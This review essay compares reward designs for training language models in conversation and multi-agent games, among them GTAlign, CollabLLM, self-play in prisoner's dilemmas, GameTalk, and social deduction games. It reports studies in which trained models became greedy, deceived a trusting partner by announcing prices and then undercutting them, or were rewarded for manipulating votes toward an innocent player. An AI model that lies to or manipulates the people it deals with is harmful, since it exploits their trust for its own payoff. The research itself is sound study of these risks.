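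A rough calculation, which does not appear in the paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose the user-only model had produced the format perfectly and nothing else had changed. Its format score on ambiguous questions would rise from 0.075 to 1, which adds 0.2 × 0.925 = 0.185 to L and brings it from 0.500 to 0.685. The joint score becomes

$$\sqrt{0.735 \times 0.685} \approx 0.71.$$

The reported score was 0.606, and GTAlign's is 0.731. About five-sixths of GTAlign's lead disappears. The same calculation for the other sets gives these results:

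| Test set | User-only model, as reported | User-only model, with format points | GTAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.438 | **0.51** | 0.500 |
| Writing | 0.558 | **0.62** | 0.590 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.606 | 0.71 | **0.731** |
| Safety | 0.550 | 0.69 | **0.714** |

The user-only model would move ahead on writing and, by a very small margin, on mathematics. These figures are approximate because they combine averages over many answers, which makes the safety result up to 0.03 too high. They also assume that the format has no downside for the user. Writing a payoff matrix takes time, and on mathematics a drop in U from 0.378 to 0.367 would eliminate the lead. But the figures also assume that the user-only model's matrix is no better, and a better matrix would raise L further.

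Developers who want the format could reward U and add a bonus for using the format, without calling that bonus anyone's welfare. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey methods that combine the welfare of several groups of people and observe that the results depend strongly on the welfare function. They class these methods as "non-game" alignment, because training maximises one combined score and no player responds to another. In GTAlign, what counts as the model's welfare affects the result at least as much as the function that combines it with the user's welfare.

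A provider could also change the payoffs after training. Zhu and colleagues stop the model once it has written its matrix, subtract a token cost from the user's payoffs, and let the model continue from the altered matrix. In their example, the reply changes from a clarifying question to a direct answer, which suits a customer who pays per token. They acknowledge that a provider could use this technique to raise its own revenue at the user's expense, but argue that a written matrix can at least be audited. They also warn that token cost is only one of the things users and providers care about, and that abrupt changes to the payoffs could make replies unstable. They do not measure whether users are better off after such a change.

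### Comparisons answer by answer

Averages don't show what happens on individual questions, so Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' answers question by question. One answer dominates another if it is better on at least one of U and L and worse on neither.

| Test set | GTAlign dominates the user-only model | User-only model dominates GTAlign | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 272 | 36 | 29 |
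| Writing | 174 | 5 | 48 |
| Ambiguous questions | 183 | 37 | 80 |
| Safety | 252 | 6 | 40 |

GTAlign also dominates the other two models more often than they dominate it on every set. But against the model trained on L alone, the most common result on every set is a trade-off, where one answer is better for the user and the other is better for the model. This happened on 206 of the 300 questions in the ambiguity collection.

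The format points also affect the counts against the user-only model, so these counts are weaker evidence of mutual benefit than they seem. GTAlign usually starts with a lead of 0.16 to 0.185 on L from the format alone, so in most cases it needs only to match the user-only model on U to dominate.

The safety counts also conflict with the averages. If GTAlign dominates on 252 of 298 questions, its U is at least as high as the rival's on all of those, yet its average U is 0.129 lower. For both to be right, its U would have to be at least 0.84 lower on average on the remaining 46 questions, on a scale that is supposed to run from 0 to 1. That is barely possible, and an error in one of the tables seems more likely. The total number of questions is also puzzling, because the counts add up to 337 for mathematics and 227 for writing, while a tenth of those collections would be 200 and 100.

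Besides coverage, Zhu and colleagues report two measures based on the Pareto frontier, the set of answers that no other answer dominates. Hypervolume is the area of possible scores below the frontier, and regret is how far answers fall short of it on average. GTAlign has the lowest regret in every comparison. But the model trained on the average of U and L has better coverage and hypervolume on two of the four sets, writing and safety. Its coverage on writing is 16.3%, compared with 9.7% for GTAlign.

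The test of the reward weights compared GTAlign only with the supervised model, and coverage stayed between 52.1% and 59.0%. GTAlign's joint welfare is nearly twice as high as that model's, so the stable results are little evidence about whether GTAlign would keep its smaller leads over the other rewards if the weights changed.

### The judge and the human raters

Qwen3-32B judged the answers both in training and in most of the tests, so any habit the model learned only because this judge rewards it would also count as progress in those tests. A different judge would have been a useful check. Zhu and colleagues list using only one base model and one judge as a limitation, which they attribute to limited computing resources.

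The risk is greatest for the factual questions in the ambiguity collection. According to the paper, accuracy alone decides the score when the question is unambiguous. But the published judge prompt contains only the question, a label for whether it is ambiguous, and the response. Without the correct answer, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge or on how plausible the response sounds. Training raised the small model's score from 0.105 to 0.923 on questions it had not seen. It can hardly have learned the answers to those questions from a few thousand others, so much of the gain must reflect the form of its replies.

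Human raters saw a much smaller difference. Three annotators rated answers to 20 questions from each of the four test sets on a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Mathematics | Writing | Ambiguous questions | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.70 | 3.20 | 4.00 | 2.95 | 3.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.75 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| GTAlign | **4.05** | **3.80** | **4.65** | **4.10** | **4.15** |

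GTAlign scored highest on all four sets, most clearly on safety, and its mean score was 11.3% higher than the supervised model's. This is the best evidence that the training improved answers in ways people notice. The annotators' ratings also cast doubt on the judge's scale, because they gave the untrained model 4.00 out of 5 on ambiguous questions, while the judge gave it 0.105 out of 1.

The study is small. Every mean for a single set is a multiple of 0.05, which is what 20 ratings would produce. If three people had each rated 20 questions separately, their 60 ratings would be very unlikely to produce multiples of 0.05 for all twelve means. The annotators may have agreed on a single rating for each question, or there may have been fewer ratings than the description suggests. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error or measure of agreement between annotators.

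The annotators did not rate the user-only model, so the study does not show whether people prefer answers from a model with a joint reward to those from a model rewarded only for user welfare. Satisfaction did correlate with joint welfare (Pearson r = 0.77). But answer quality counts towards both U and L, and the paper does not report how satisfaction correlates with U or with answer quality alone, either of which might predict it just as well.

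The annotators also rated finished replies and did not talk to the model. A clarifying question uses up one of the user's turns, so it is worth asking only if it makes the next reply better. Someone who never answers the question can't judge whether it was worth asking, only whether it sounds sensible.

Zhu and colleagues last revised their preprint in November 2025. As of October 2026, it appears to have no published peer review, independent replication or follow-up study.

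### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

The earlier *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the same problem by simulating how the user would respond and training the assistant on the simulated long-run result of each reply. Its reward does not include the model's welfare.

They start from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When it writes a reply, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays a user with a hidden goal, such as an article it wants written, and the two continue the conversation for up to two more turns. This happens three times for each reply. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

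$$R = S - \min(\lambda T,\,1) + J$$

S is success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. T is the number of tokens in the conversation, a proxy for the user's effort, and λ sets the penalty per token. For code and mathematics, the penalty is 0.5 points per 1,000 tokens. J is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how well the assistant engages with the user.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The base model immediately writes code that puts everything in lower case and removes common words, wrongly assuming that the user wants this. The trained model first asks what the user wants. A judge that rates only the immediate reply for helpfulness scores the code higher because it looks more complete. A check of task success gives both replies zero, since one contains the wrong code and the other contains none. Once the simulated conversation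 continues, the question scores much higher because it leads to code that works.

Wu and colleagues tested this difference on the writing task. Versions of the model trained with the same kind of reward but no simulated future turns did worse on document quality, length and interactivity than versions trained with one to three. GTAlign's reward is also immediate, so it can favour a clarifying question only if the judge already rates asking highly.

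The table compares a base model instructed to ask questions with the version of CollabLLM that did best overall. Wu and colleagues trained that version with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse replies.

| Task and measure of success | Success, prompted base | Success, CollabLLM | Tokens, prompted base | Tokens, CollabLLM | Interactivity, prompted base | Interactivity, CollabLLM |
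|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (overlap with the target text) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 2,180 | 2,000 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code (tests passed) | 11.0% | 13.0% | 1,510 | 1,310 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics (correct answers) | 12.5% | 16.5% | 2,900 | 2,370 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Wu and colleagues summarise these gains as 18.5% in task success, 13.3% in efficiency and 46.3% in interactivity. The success rates remain low, and the percentages look large partly because the starting points were small. The interactivity figure is the least informative, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was told to give top marks to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions, and the reward had already trained the model to score well on this kind of measure.

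Training on code also made the model ask for clarification more often on a different task. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on code with questions from Abg-CoQA, which Zhu and colleagues call Ambig-CoQA. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the base model. But it also asked many more unnecessary questions, answering only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. GTAlign's score of 0.816 on this collection is not comparable with these results, because its judge also accepts an answer that covers several readings.

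The simulated users share a weakness with any model-based test. They were told to be vague at first and to save effort, which creates the kind of conversation in which asking questions helps. Wu and colleagues therefore also ran a study with 201 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three anonymous assistants over at least eight turns, and rated the conversation every three turns.

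CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6%. People spent 10.4% less time with it than with the base model and 15.6% less than with the prompted version. About 57% of its users rated their document "very good", compared with 39% for the base model. Ratings of the base model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM kept rising, which a study of single replies could not have detected. Some users complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

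The design of this study also favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants had to write down their ideas beforehand but were told not to paste all their notes into the chat at once, and they could not finish in fewer than eight turns. The study left out a model trained on immediate rewards, so the only evidence that the benefit comes from looking ahead is from simulated users.

In a peer-reviewed paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wu and colleagues showed that an assistant can learn to ask useful questions from a reward that covers only the user's side. Neither study had people hold whole conversations with both GTAlign and the user-only model, as a fair test of GTAlign's central claim would require.

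## Training each speaker on its own payoff

The simulated user in CollabLLM had no payoff and was not trained. But when two agents bargain or set prices, each has a payoff that depends on what the other does, and both may be learning. The simplest way to train them is to use ordinary reinforcement learning and reward each agent for its own payoff. Piche and colleagues call this naive multi-agent training because each agent's training does not account for the other's learning.

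Researchers have known since the 1990s that small neural networks learn to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when each is trained on its own payoff. Language models could plausibly cooperate more, since their earlier training has already given them human-like social norms.

### From own payoff to defection

The argument that naive training ends in selfish play has three premises: defecting gives a higher immediate payoff, the partner doesn't retaliate enough to cancel the gain, and the learner treats its partner's behavior as fixed.

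Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore brings an immediate gain of 1 + q, which is between 1 and 2 points.

Retaliation could still make defection lower an agent's score, because the score for each move includes payoffs from later rounds. In their prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues discount these payoffs by 10% per round. Suppose a partner always cooperates after cooperation, but after a defection it retaliates with probability d by defecting once. An agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points now and loses an average of 3d points in the next round, or 2.7d after discounting. Defecting is a net loss only when d exceeds 0.74, so the partner must punish about three defections in four.

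In the basic formula for reinforcement learning, each agent's own advantage multiplies the gradient for its own action. The learner treats its partner as fixed because no term in the formula represents how the partner's weights will change after the partner loses points to a defection.

Suppose both agents cooperate 80% of the time, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Each averages 2.76 points a round. Cooperating has an advantage of −0.36 and defecting an advantage of +1.44, so training makes both agents defect more often. As the cooperation rate falls, the gain from defecting over cooperating shrinks from 1.8 points towards 1. Each update improves an agent's payoff against its partner's current policy, but together the updates lead both agents to always defect and average 1 point each.

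Self-play doesn't solve this, even though a change in the shared weights changes both players at once. The formula credits each copy only for its own action, so it doesn't account for the fact that making one copy greedier also makes its partner greedier.

In a fully cooperative game, both players always receive the same payoff, so neither can gain by defecting at the other's expense, and a selfish update that helps one helps both. Treating the partner as fixed can still lead to a poor outcome. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If each starts out choosing A less than a quarter of the time, B is the better reply, and naive training leads both to settle on B, the worse convention. Most earlier work on training several language models together used cooperative games, according to Piche and colleagues, so it could not have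 revealed a drift towards exploitation.

### Three test games

Piche and colleagues built three games of ten rounds each. One is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Because the models were probably trained on text about this game, the researchers left its name out of the prompt and called the two actions A and B. They found no difference between training on games of fixed length and games of random length, so a predictable last round is unlikely to explain their results.

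In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each type of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to each agent, and both can see all the values. The values always differ for at least one type, but the whole collection is worth the same to both agents. (The printed prompt gives a range of 1 to 20, but the reported scores match values of 1 and 10.) The agents simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If agents a and b claim p_a and p_b of the ten hats, agent a receives

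$$\frac{10\,p_a}{\max(10,\; p_a+p_b)}.$$

Each agent gets what it claimed if the claims add up to ten or less. Otherwise, the program divides the items in proportion to the claims. Claiming all ten is best in a single round, because a larger claim brings a larger share whatever the other agent does.

Suppose Alice values hats at 10 and the other items at 1, while Bob values books at 10 and the other items at 1. If Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books and they split the balls, each gets 105 points. If both claim everything, each gets half of everything, worth 60 points. If Alice claims everything while Bob claims only his share of the cooperative division, she gets 111.7 and he gets 53.3. The four payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma.

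Trust-and-Split adds conversation. The agents divide ten coins, and each privately receives a different hand from rock, paper and scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. An agent holding rock can't tell whether its partner has paper or scissors, so it doesn't know which value applies. Before claiming coins, the agents take turns sending one free-form message each. The game divides the coins by the same rule as Split No-Comm, then shows both agents the hands and claims.

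Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors, so a coin is worth 10 to her and 1 to him.

| Alice claims | Bob claims | Alice's coins | Bob's coins | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | **100** |
| 10 | 5 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 66.7 | 3.3 | 70 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50 | **5** | 55 |

By claiming all the coins, Bob gains 5 points and costs Alice 50. He has a reason to hold back only if he expects Alice to do the same when he has the winning hand. Since each agent has the winning hand half the time on average, the choice between yielding with a losing hand and always claiming ten leads to these average payoffs per round:

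| | Partner yields | Partner always claims 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Agent always claims 10** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

An agent gains only 2.5 points a round by being greedy, whatever its partner does. When both are greedy, each scores 22.5 points less than if both had yielded. The temptation to be greedy is mild for a prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation has a fairly good chance in this game.

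### What naive training did to the models

Piche and colleagues trained open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models (4 to 8 billion parameters) against themselves. All of them ended up playing greedily in all three games.

In the disguised prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the mutual-defection payoff and fell to it during training. In the two division games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy payoff before falling back to it. The Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play, so training removed little cooperation in those games.

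The agents consistently became greedy. In Trust-and-Split, agents from eight runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged exactly 27.5 points when playing themselves, which is what two players earn if they always claim everything. In Split No-Comm, agents claimed the maximum of every item, even the ones they valued less. More varied partners didn't help. When the model played about half its games against earlier versions of itself, all three runs in each game still became greedy, and those in the prisoner's dilemma ended at 1.0 points a round.

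In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all ten coins. An agent that will claim everything anyway has no use for information about the other's hand, so neither lying to it nor telling it the truth gains anything. Training therefore did not reward the models for changing their habit of answering honestly. Honest messages are poor evidence of cooperation, which depends on what the agents do with the information.

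The experiment supports the argument's conclusion for small models in two-player games, and it shows that a model's existing social norms are not enough to resist training on its own payoff. Rewarding the sum of both payoffs changes one of the argument's premises, as does using a learning rule, such as Advantage Alignment, that takes the partner's response into account.

### Learning to talk a fixed partner round

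If the partner can't learn, treating it as fixed is no longer a mistake, and messages become useful if they can change its behaviour. *GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in conversation with an untrained copy of itself. Before each turn, the model writes reasoning that its partner can't see. It then sends a message, makes a move, or does both, depending on the game. Each side gets at most five turns.

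The researchers used three games:

- In rock-paper-scissors, the players can chat before they choose.
- In a pricing game called Bertrand competition, two firms set prices for five rounds, and the cheaper firm makes all the sales. If the prices are equal, they share the market. Both would do well by keeping prices high, but each can gain by going slightly below the other.
- In a bargaining game, a shopkeeper and a wholesaler must agree on a quantity and a price. The trained model plays the shopkeeper.

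The main difficulty is working out which message deserves credit for the final result. For GRPO, Conchello Vendrell and colleagues stop a conversation at one of the model's turns, have the model write eight different replies, and continue each of the eight conversations to the end. They then compare the results and train the model only on the replies at that turn. For direct preference optimization (DPO), the method behind the best version of CollabLLM, they take pairs of replies from the same branches. The third method, Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), selects the most successful complete conversations and trains the model to imitate all of its turns in them.

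The reward is the model's own payoff plus two bonuses. The first is for messages that an LLM judge rates as natural-sounding. The second, called leverage, measures how much the model could earn by responding optimally to its partner's next move. If the partner is likely to play rock, leverage is high because paper would usually win. The leverage bonus rewards the model for making its partner exploitable, and it is weighted ten times as heavily as the payoff.

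In a preliminary test, the trained model was not allowed to play paper. The untrained model won 17% of games, a model trained on its payoff alone won 42%, and adding the leverage bonus raised this to 56%. A bonus for correctly predicting the partner's moves led to only 21%, so influencing the partner mattered more than understanding it.

| Game and measure | Untrained | GRPO | DPO | STaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
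| Rock-paper-scissors, games won | 31.3% | **73.4%** | 70.8% | 51.1% |
| Pricing, share of the maximum possible profit | −0.12 | 0.22 | **0.44** | −0.05 |
| Bargaining power (0.5 is an even deal) | 0.38 | 0.75 | **0.82** | 0.34 |

GRPO and DPO improved the model's results in every game. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues say that all the trained agents substantially outperformed the untrained one, but in bargaining the agent trained with STaR did slightly worse than the untrained one. They give no margins of error.

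The partners did not share in these gains. They couldn't in rock-paper-scissors, which is a zero-sum game, but in the pricing game both firms could have profited. Two firms that cooperated perfectly would each earn 0.5 of the maximum profit. The DPO model earned 0.44, less than it would have under full cooperation, and its partner earned almost nothing. The relative advantage score, where 0 means both players do equally well, rose from −0.73 before training to 0.995. If this score is the difference between the two profits divided by their sum, the partner earned about 0.25% of what the trained model did.

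A published conversation shows how this happened. The firms sell face cream that costs $70 to make, and nobody will pay more than $300. In the opening round, the trained model calls $130 "a safe bet" but charges $110. Later it agrees that $135 is fair but charges $123. In the last round it proposes that both accept $130, but it charges $112. The partner asks between $135 and $150 throughout and never makes a sale.

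Under the game's rules, the trained model made a profit of $214,910 over the five rounds. If both firms had charged the best joint price of $185, each would have made about $165,300. The deception therefore earned the model about $50,000 more than cooperation would have, cost its partner $165,300, and reduced their combined profit by 35%. It worked because the partner kept trusting the model's suggestions. A partner that matched the low prices would have taken half of the profit.

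The example from the bargaining game is even more lopsided. The wholesaler pays $40 to produce a pair of boots and sells 15 pairs at $8.33 each, for a loss of $475. Walking away would have cost it nothing. But its opening offer, before the trained model had written anything, was already $30 a pair, $10 below cost. Part of the trained model's success therefore comes from a partner that can't keep track of its own costs, and a more competent partner might be harder to exploit. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the strategies on people.

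GameTalk and the self-play of Piche and colleagues point to different problems with own-payoff training. Two learners trained together make each other greedy, and both end up with little. A single learner with a trusting, unchanging partner can do well, and it learns to lie because lies raise its payoff. Neither outcome would count as mutual welfare in the pricing game. However, GameTalk is an imperfect test of own-payoff reward because its leverage bonus directly rewards influence over the partner.

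### When winning is the only signal

Own-payoff training doesn't always produce a consistent strategy, selfish or otherwise. Before choosing GTAlign's reward, Zhu and colleagues tried to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three classic games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. The second was Rubinstein bargaining, in which two players make alternating offers and delay reduces their payoffs. The third was a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the other must interpret its signal. Rewards fluctuated widely during training and did not settle.

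Zhu and colleagues also tested whether training on the games had improved the model's mathematics. Over five repetitions, its accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.3% on one large test set and fell from 33.6% to 29.2% on another. Some small test sets showed larger gains, but with large margins of error. They saw no systematic benefit and decided to write the game into the model's reasoning instead.

Reinforcement learning can teach games to a language model despite their failure, since Piche and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to play stable, though greedy, strategies. Reducing noise may explain part of the difference. In their tests of Advantage Alignment, learning in Trust-and-Split stalled when they stopped limiting comparisons to games with the same random starting conditions.

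The problem is worse in games with many players and a single result at the end. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which some players have secret roles and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. They trained one player at a time among untrained models, rewarding it with 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

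In six games, this reward produced no reliable improvement. In Werewolf, the success rate climbed to about 0.88 during training and ended at 0.38. In Deception, a game about finding a murderer from clues, it peaked at 0.75 and fell back to 0.50. One Night Werewolf finished close to where it started. Avalon improved from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over training. Secret Hitler had the best result, with a final rate of 0.63, perhaps because its elections and policy votes give clearer evidence of who is on which side.

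Zhang and colleagues blame the reward, which is a single number at the end of a long discussion. A player can argue well and lose because others voted badly, or say something foolish and still win, so it is hard to tell from the reward which messages helped. In the prisoner's dilemma, each defection earns extra points in the same round, which makes the selfish strategy easy to find.

One role in Avalon supports this explanation. If the evil side is losing, its Assassin can still win the game by naming Merlin, a good player who secretly knows who is evil. The Assassin's result depends heavily on this single guess, and it was the only one of four roles to show clear and lasting improvement under the same win-or-lose reward. Training on that reward also led it to take little part in most of the conversation. Its messages became much shorter, and it gave brief agreement during discussions and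 focused on the guess.

Training became more reliable when Zhang and colleagues rewarded narrower skills. In Avalon, rewarding a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for inferring hidden roles from the discussion raised its accuracy from about 55% to 78%. They also rewarded influence in One Night Werewolf, where the trained model played the Minion, who helps the hidden werewolf. Its reward depended on getting the others to vote for an innocent player it had chosen. All five models improved, though the gain in the share of votes for the chosen target ranged from 2.1% to 28.7%.

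The researchers then combined the two rewards and trained all the players on one side together. They recorded wins separately rather than using them as the main reward. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from almost zero to 65–75% in Avalon. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained villagers won 72–96% of their games against wolves played by nine other models. These games are purely competitive between the sides, but teammates win or lose together, so none of them can profit by betraying the rest.

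Independent ratings of the games are weaker evidence. Raters gave the trained players an average of 2.52 out of 5 for overall value, compared with 1.43 for the untrained ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as invited people. But they also repeat the comparison without the games in which the model Qwen3.7-Plus played the wolves, to rule out an overlap between that opponent and their "scalable evaluator". This suggests a model supplied many of the ratings. One model's training curve in the preprint is also unfinished, and the researchers call it a placeholder.

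Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding influence alone can produce "effective but misaligned influence". They recommend checking whether someone changed their mind, whether the evidence justifies the change, and whether it is good for the people affected. A reward for the speaker's own payoff includes neither of the last two checks.

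## Rewarding the partner's outcome as well

A developer can counter the greed that own-payoff training produces by adding part of the partner's payoff to the reward:

$$r = \text{own payoff} + w \times \text{partner's payoff}$$

The weight w sets how much a point for the partner counts compared with a point for the agent. The agent maximizes only its own payoff at w = 0, the sum of the two payoffs at w = 1, and its lead over the partner at w = −1.

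### How much weight cooperation needs

The table shows the reward in the standard prisoner's dilemma, with the better reply to each of the partner's actions in bold.

| Partner's action | Agent's reply | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperate | 3 | 4.5 | **6** |
| Cooperates | Defect | **5** | **5** | 5 |
| Defects | Cooperate | 0 | **2.5** | **5** |
| Defects | Defect | **1** | 1.5 | 2 |

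If the partner cooperates, cooperating costs the agent T − R = 2 points and gives the partner R − S = 3 more. If the partner defects, cooperating costs the agent P − S = 1 point and gives the partner T − P = 4 more. Cooperation is therefore a best response when

$$w \ge \frac{T-R}{R-S} = \frac{2}{3}\ \text{(partner cooperates)}, \qquad w \ge \frac{P-S}{T-P} = \frac{1}{4}\ \text{(partner defects)}.$$

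Once w reaches 2/3, cooperation is a best response whatever the partner does.

Smaller weights can make exploitation stable. With a weight between 1/4 and 2/3, an agent does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. If two agents both have w = 0.5, the only equilibria without random choices are the two in which one defects and the other cooperates.

In a single round of this game, no weight w makes an agent both cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, because the first requires w to be at least 2/3 and the second requires it to be below 1/4. Such a weight exists only if T − R is smaller than P − S. With R = 4 and P = 2, for example, any w between 1/4 and 2/3 would work.

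Yielding takes much less altruism in Trust-and-Split, the coin game with private hands. By being greedy, an agent gains 2.5 points a round and lowers its partner's score by 25, whether or not the partner is greedy too. Yielding is therefore the better strategy for any w above 0.1. Because this threshold is the same against greedy and yielding partners, a fixed weight again produces agents that always yield or agents that never do.

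### One negotiation game with three objectives

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained models with w = 0, 1 and −1 in the same game, Deal or No Deal. Two players discuss how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a different, private set of values for the items. Each then submits a claim. If the claims add up exactly to the items available, each player scores the value of its share, up to 10 points; otherwise both score zero.

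The researchers used GPT-3.5, then the most capable model that OpenAI allowed the public to fine-tune. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the conversations with above-average rewards. They also recruited 60 people, who had 1,175 conversations with the models and earned $0.20 for each point.

| Measure | w = 0, before → after | w = 1, before → after |
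|---|---|---|
| Reward, playing a copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Reward, playing people (best round) | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Agreement with a copy | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Agreement with people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Pareto-efficient outcomes with a copy | 2.2% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Pareto-efficient outcomes with people | 8.9% → 49.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

The two columns use different reward scales because the summed reward counts both players' points. A reward of 12.1 is about 6 points per player, hardly more than the 5.8 under the selfish objective. The summed reward led to more efficient deals between copies, with each player getting roughly 6.6 points per completed deal instead of 6.0, but slightly fewer games ended in a deal.

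The advantage did not carry over to people. After ten rounds, the model trained on the summed reward reached fewer agreements with people than the selfish one, and fewer of its outcomes were Pareto-efficient. Its rewards with people had peaked earlier and were already declining. Its conversations had become much longer, while the selfish model's had become shorter. Liao and colleagues attribute part of the low agreement rate to human error.

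Most of the improvement under both objectives came from learning to finish the game. The untrained model reached an agreement with a copy of itself in only 7% of games and often invented items or changed its own values midway. Fine-tuning it once on successful games played by GPT-4 raised its cooperative reward to 11.3, close to what ten rounds of self-play achieved. Liao and colleagues saw no sign that self-play had taught high-level negotiating tactics.

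The selfish objective worked well here, though Piche and colleagues found that it led to greed, because the two games have different rules. In Deal or No Deal, two players who both claim everything get nothing, so a selfish player needs a deal its partner will accept. Trust-and-Split divides the coins in proportion to the claims, so a selfish player always gains by claiming everything. A weight on the partner's payoff matters most in games like Trust-and-Split.

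With w = −1, the model learned to reach agreements with its copy but did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it routinely failed to reach agreements with people. Any unequal deal leaves one player behind, and that player prefers no deal.

### Moral rules and worked examples

Developers can also base the reward on a moral rule. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, with PPO on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their "utilitarian" reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, while their "deontological" reward penalizes the model for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated.

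The utilitarian model learned to cooperate whatever its opponent did, as the table for w = 1 predicts. The deontological rule forbids only defecting against a cooperator. Suppose a developer subtracts a penalty of 3 from the agent's own payoff for breaking the rule, and the partner repeats its last move. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating, while defecting against a defector still earns 1, more than the 0 for cooperating. The agent therefore does best by cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors, which no fixed weight can achieve with these payoffs.

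In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o by imitation, without giving it payoffs for its choices. They computed the best strategy for a chosen set of preferences and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to reproduce the calculation and the answer.

They trained a "rational" version that maximizes its own expected payoff and a "moral" version based on an economic model called *homo moralis*. The moral version maximizes

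$$u = (1-\kappa) \times \text{own expected payoff} + \kappa \times \text{own payoff if the partner acted the same way}.$$

The second term represents Kant's idea of acting only on rules that everyone could follow. The partner's payoff does not appear in the formula, so this is not altruism, although it often leads to the same action. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability q then gets 1.5 + 1.5q from cooperating and 1 + 2q from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good for every q.

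Each version learned from 400 examples of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. The payoffs differed in every example. Lu and colleagues then tested the models on six sets of payoffs and compared them with 112 people from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger.

| Player | Cooperates when moving first | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
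|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Rational version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

GPT-4o was already far more cooperative than people, and moral training made it slightly less cooperative. The moral version always returned cooperation under five of the six sets of payoffs. Under the other set (T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10), it did so only 32% of the time, which accounts for the whole decrease in returned cooperation.

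This exception makes sense under the formula. If both players cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, each gets 10 half the time and 90 the other half, averaging 50, whereas each gets only 45 if both always cooperate. GPT-4o without fine-tuning returned cooperation 90% of the time even here, so the examples seem to have taught the model to respond to payoffs, not just to be nicer.

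The rational version shows the weakness of imitation. It always cooperated when moving first, although its stated beliefs favoured defecting. With payoffs of 90, 55, 20 and 10, those beliefs give cooperating an expected payoff of about 32 points and defecting about 52. Lu and colleagues suspect that the examples they selected caused this, because cooperating first was the best move in many of them. A model trained on payoffs would at least have lost points for this error.

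*MoralReason* (2025), another project on training models to follow moral frameworks, objects that both of these methods have been limited to particular games. It also argues that the test games of Tennant and colleagues are too similar to the training game to show general moral behaviour.

### The cost of unconditional generosity

The main objection to rewarding the partner's payoff is that a greedy partner can exploit an agent trained this way. Piche and colleagues tested this in Trust-and-Split by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the sum of both payoffs. They paired the agents from eight training runs with each other and with the greedy agents trained only on their own payoffs.

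| Pair | Summed-reward agent | Greedy agent | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two summed-reward agents | 49.9 each | – | **99.8** |
| One of each | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
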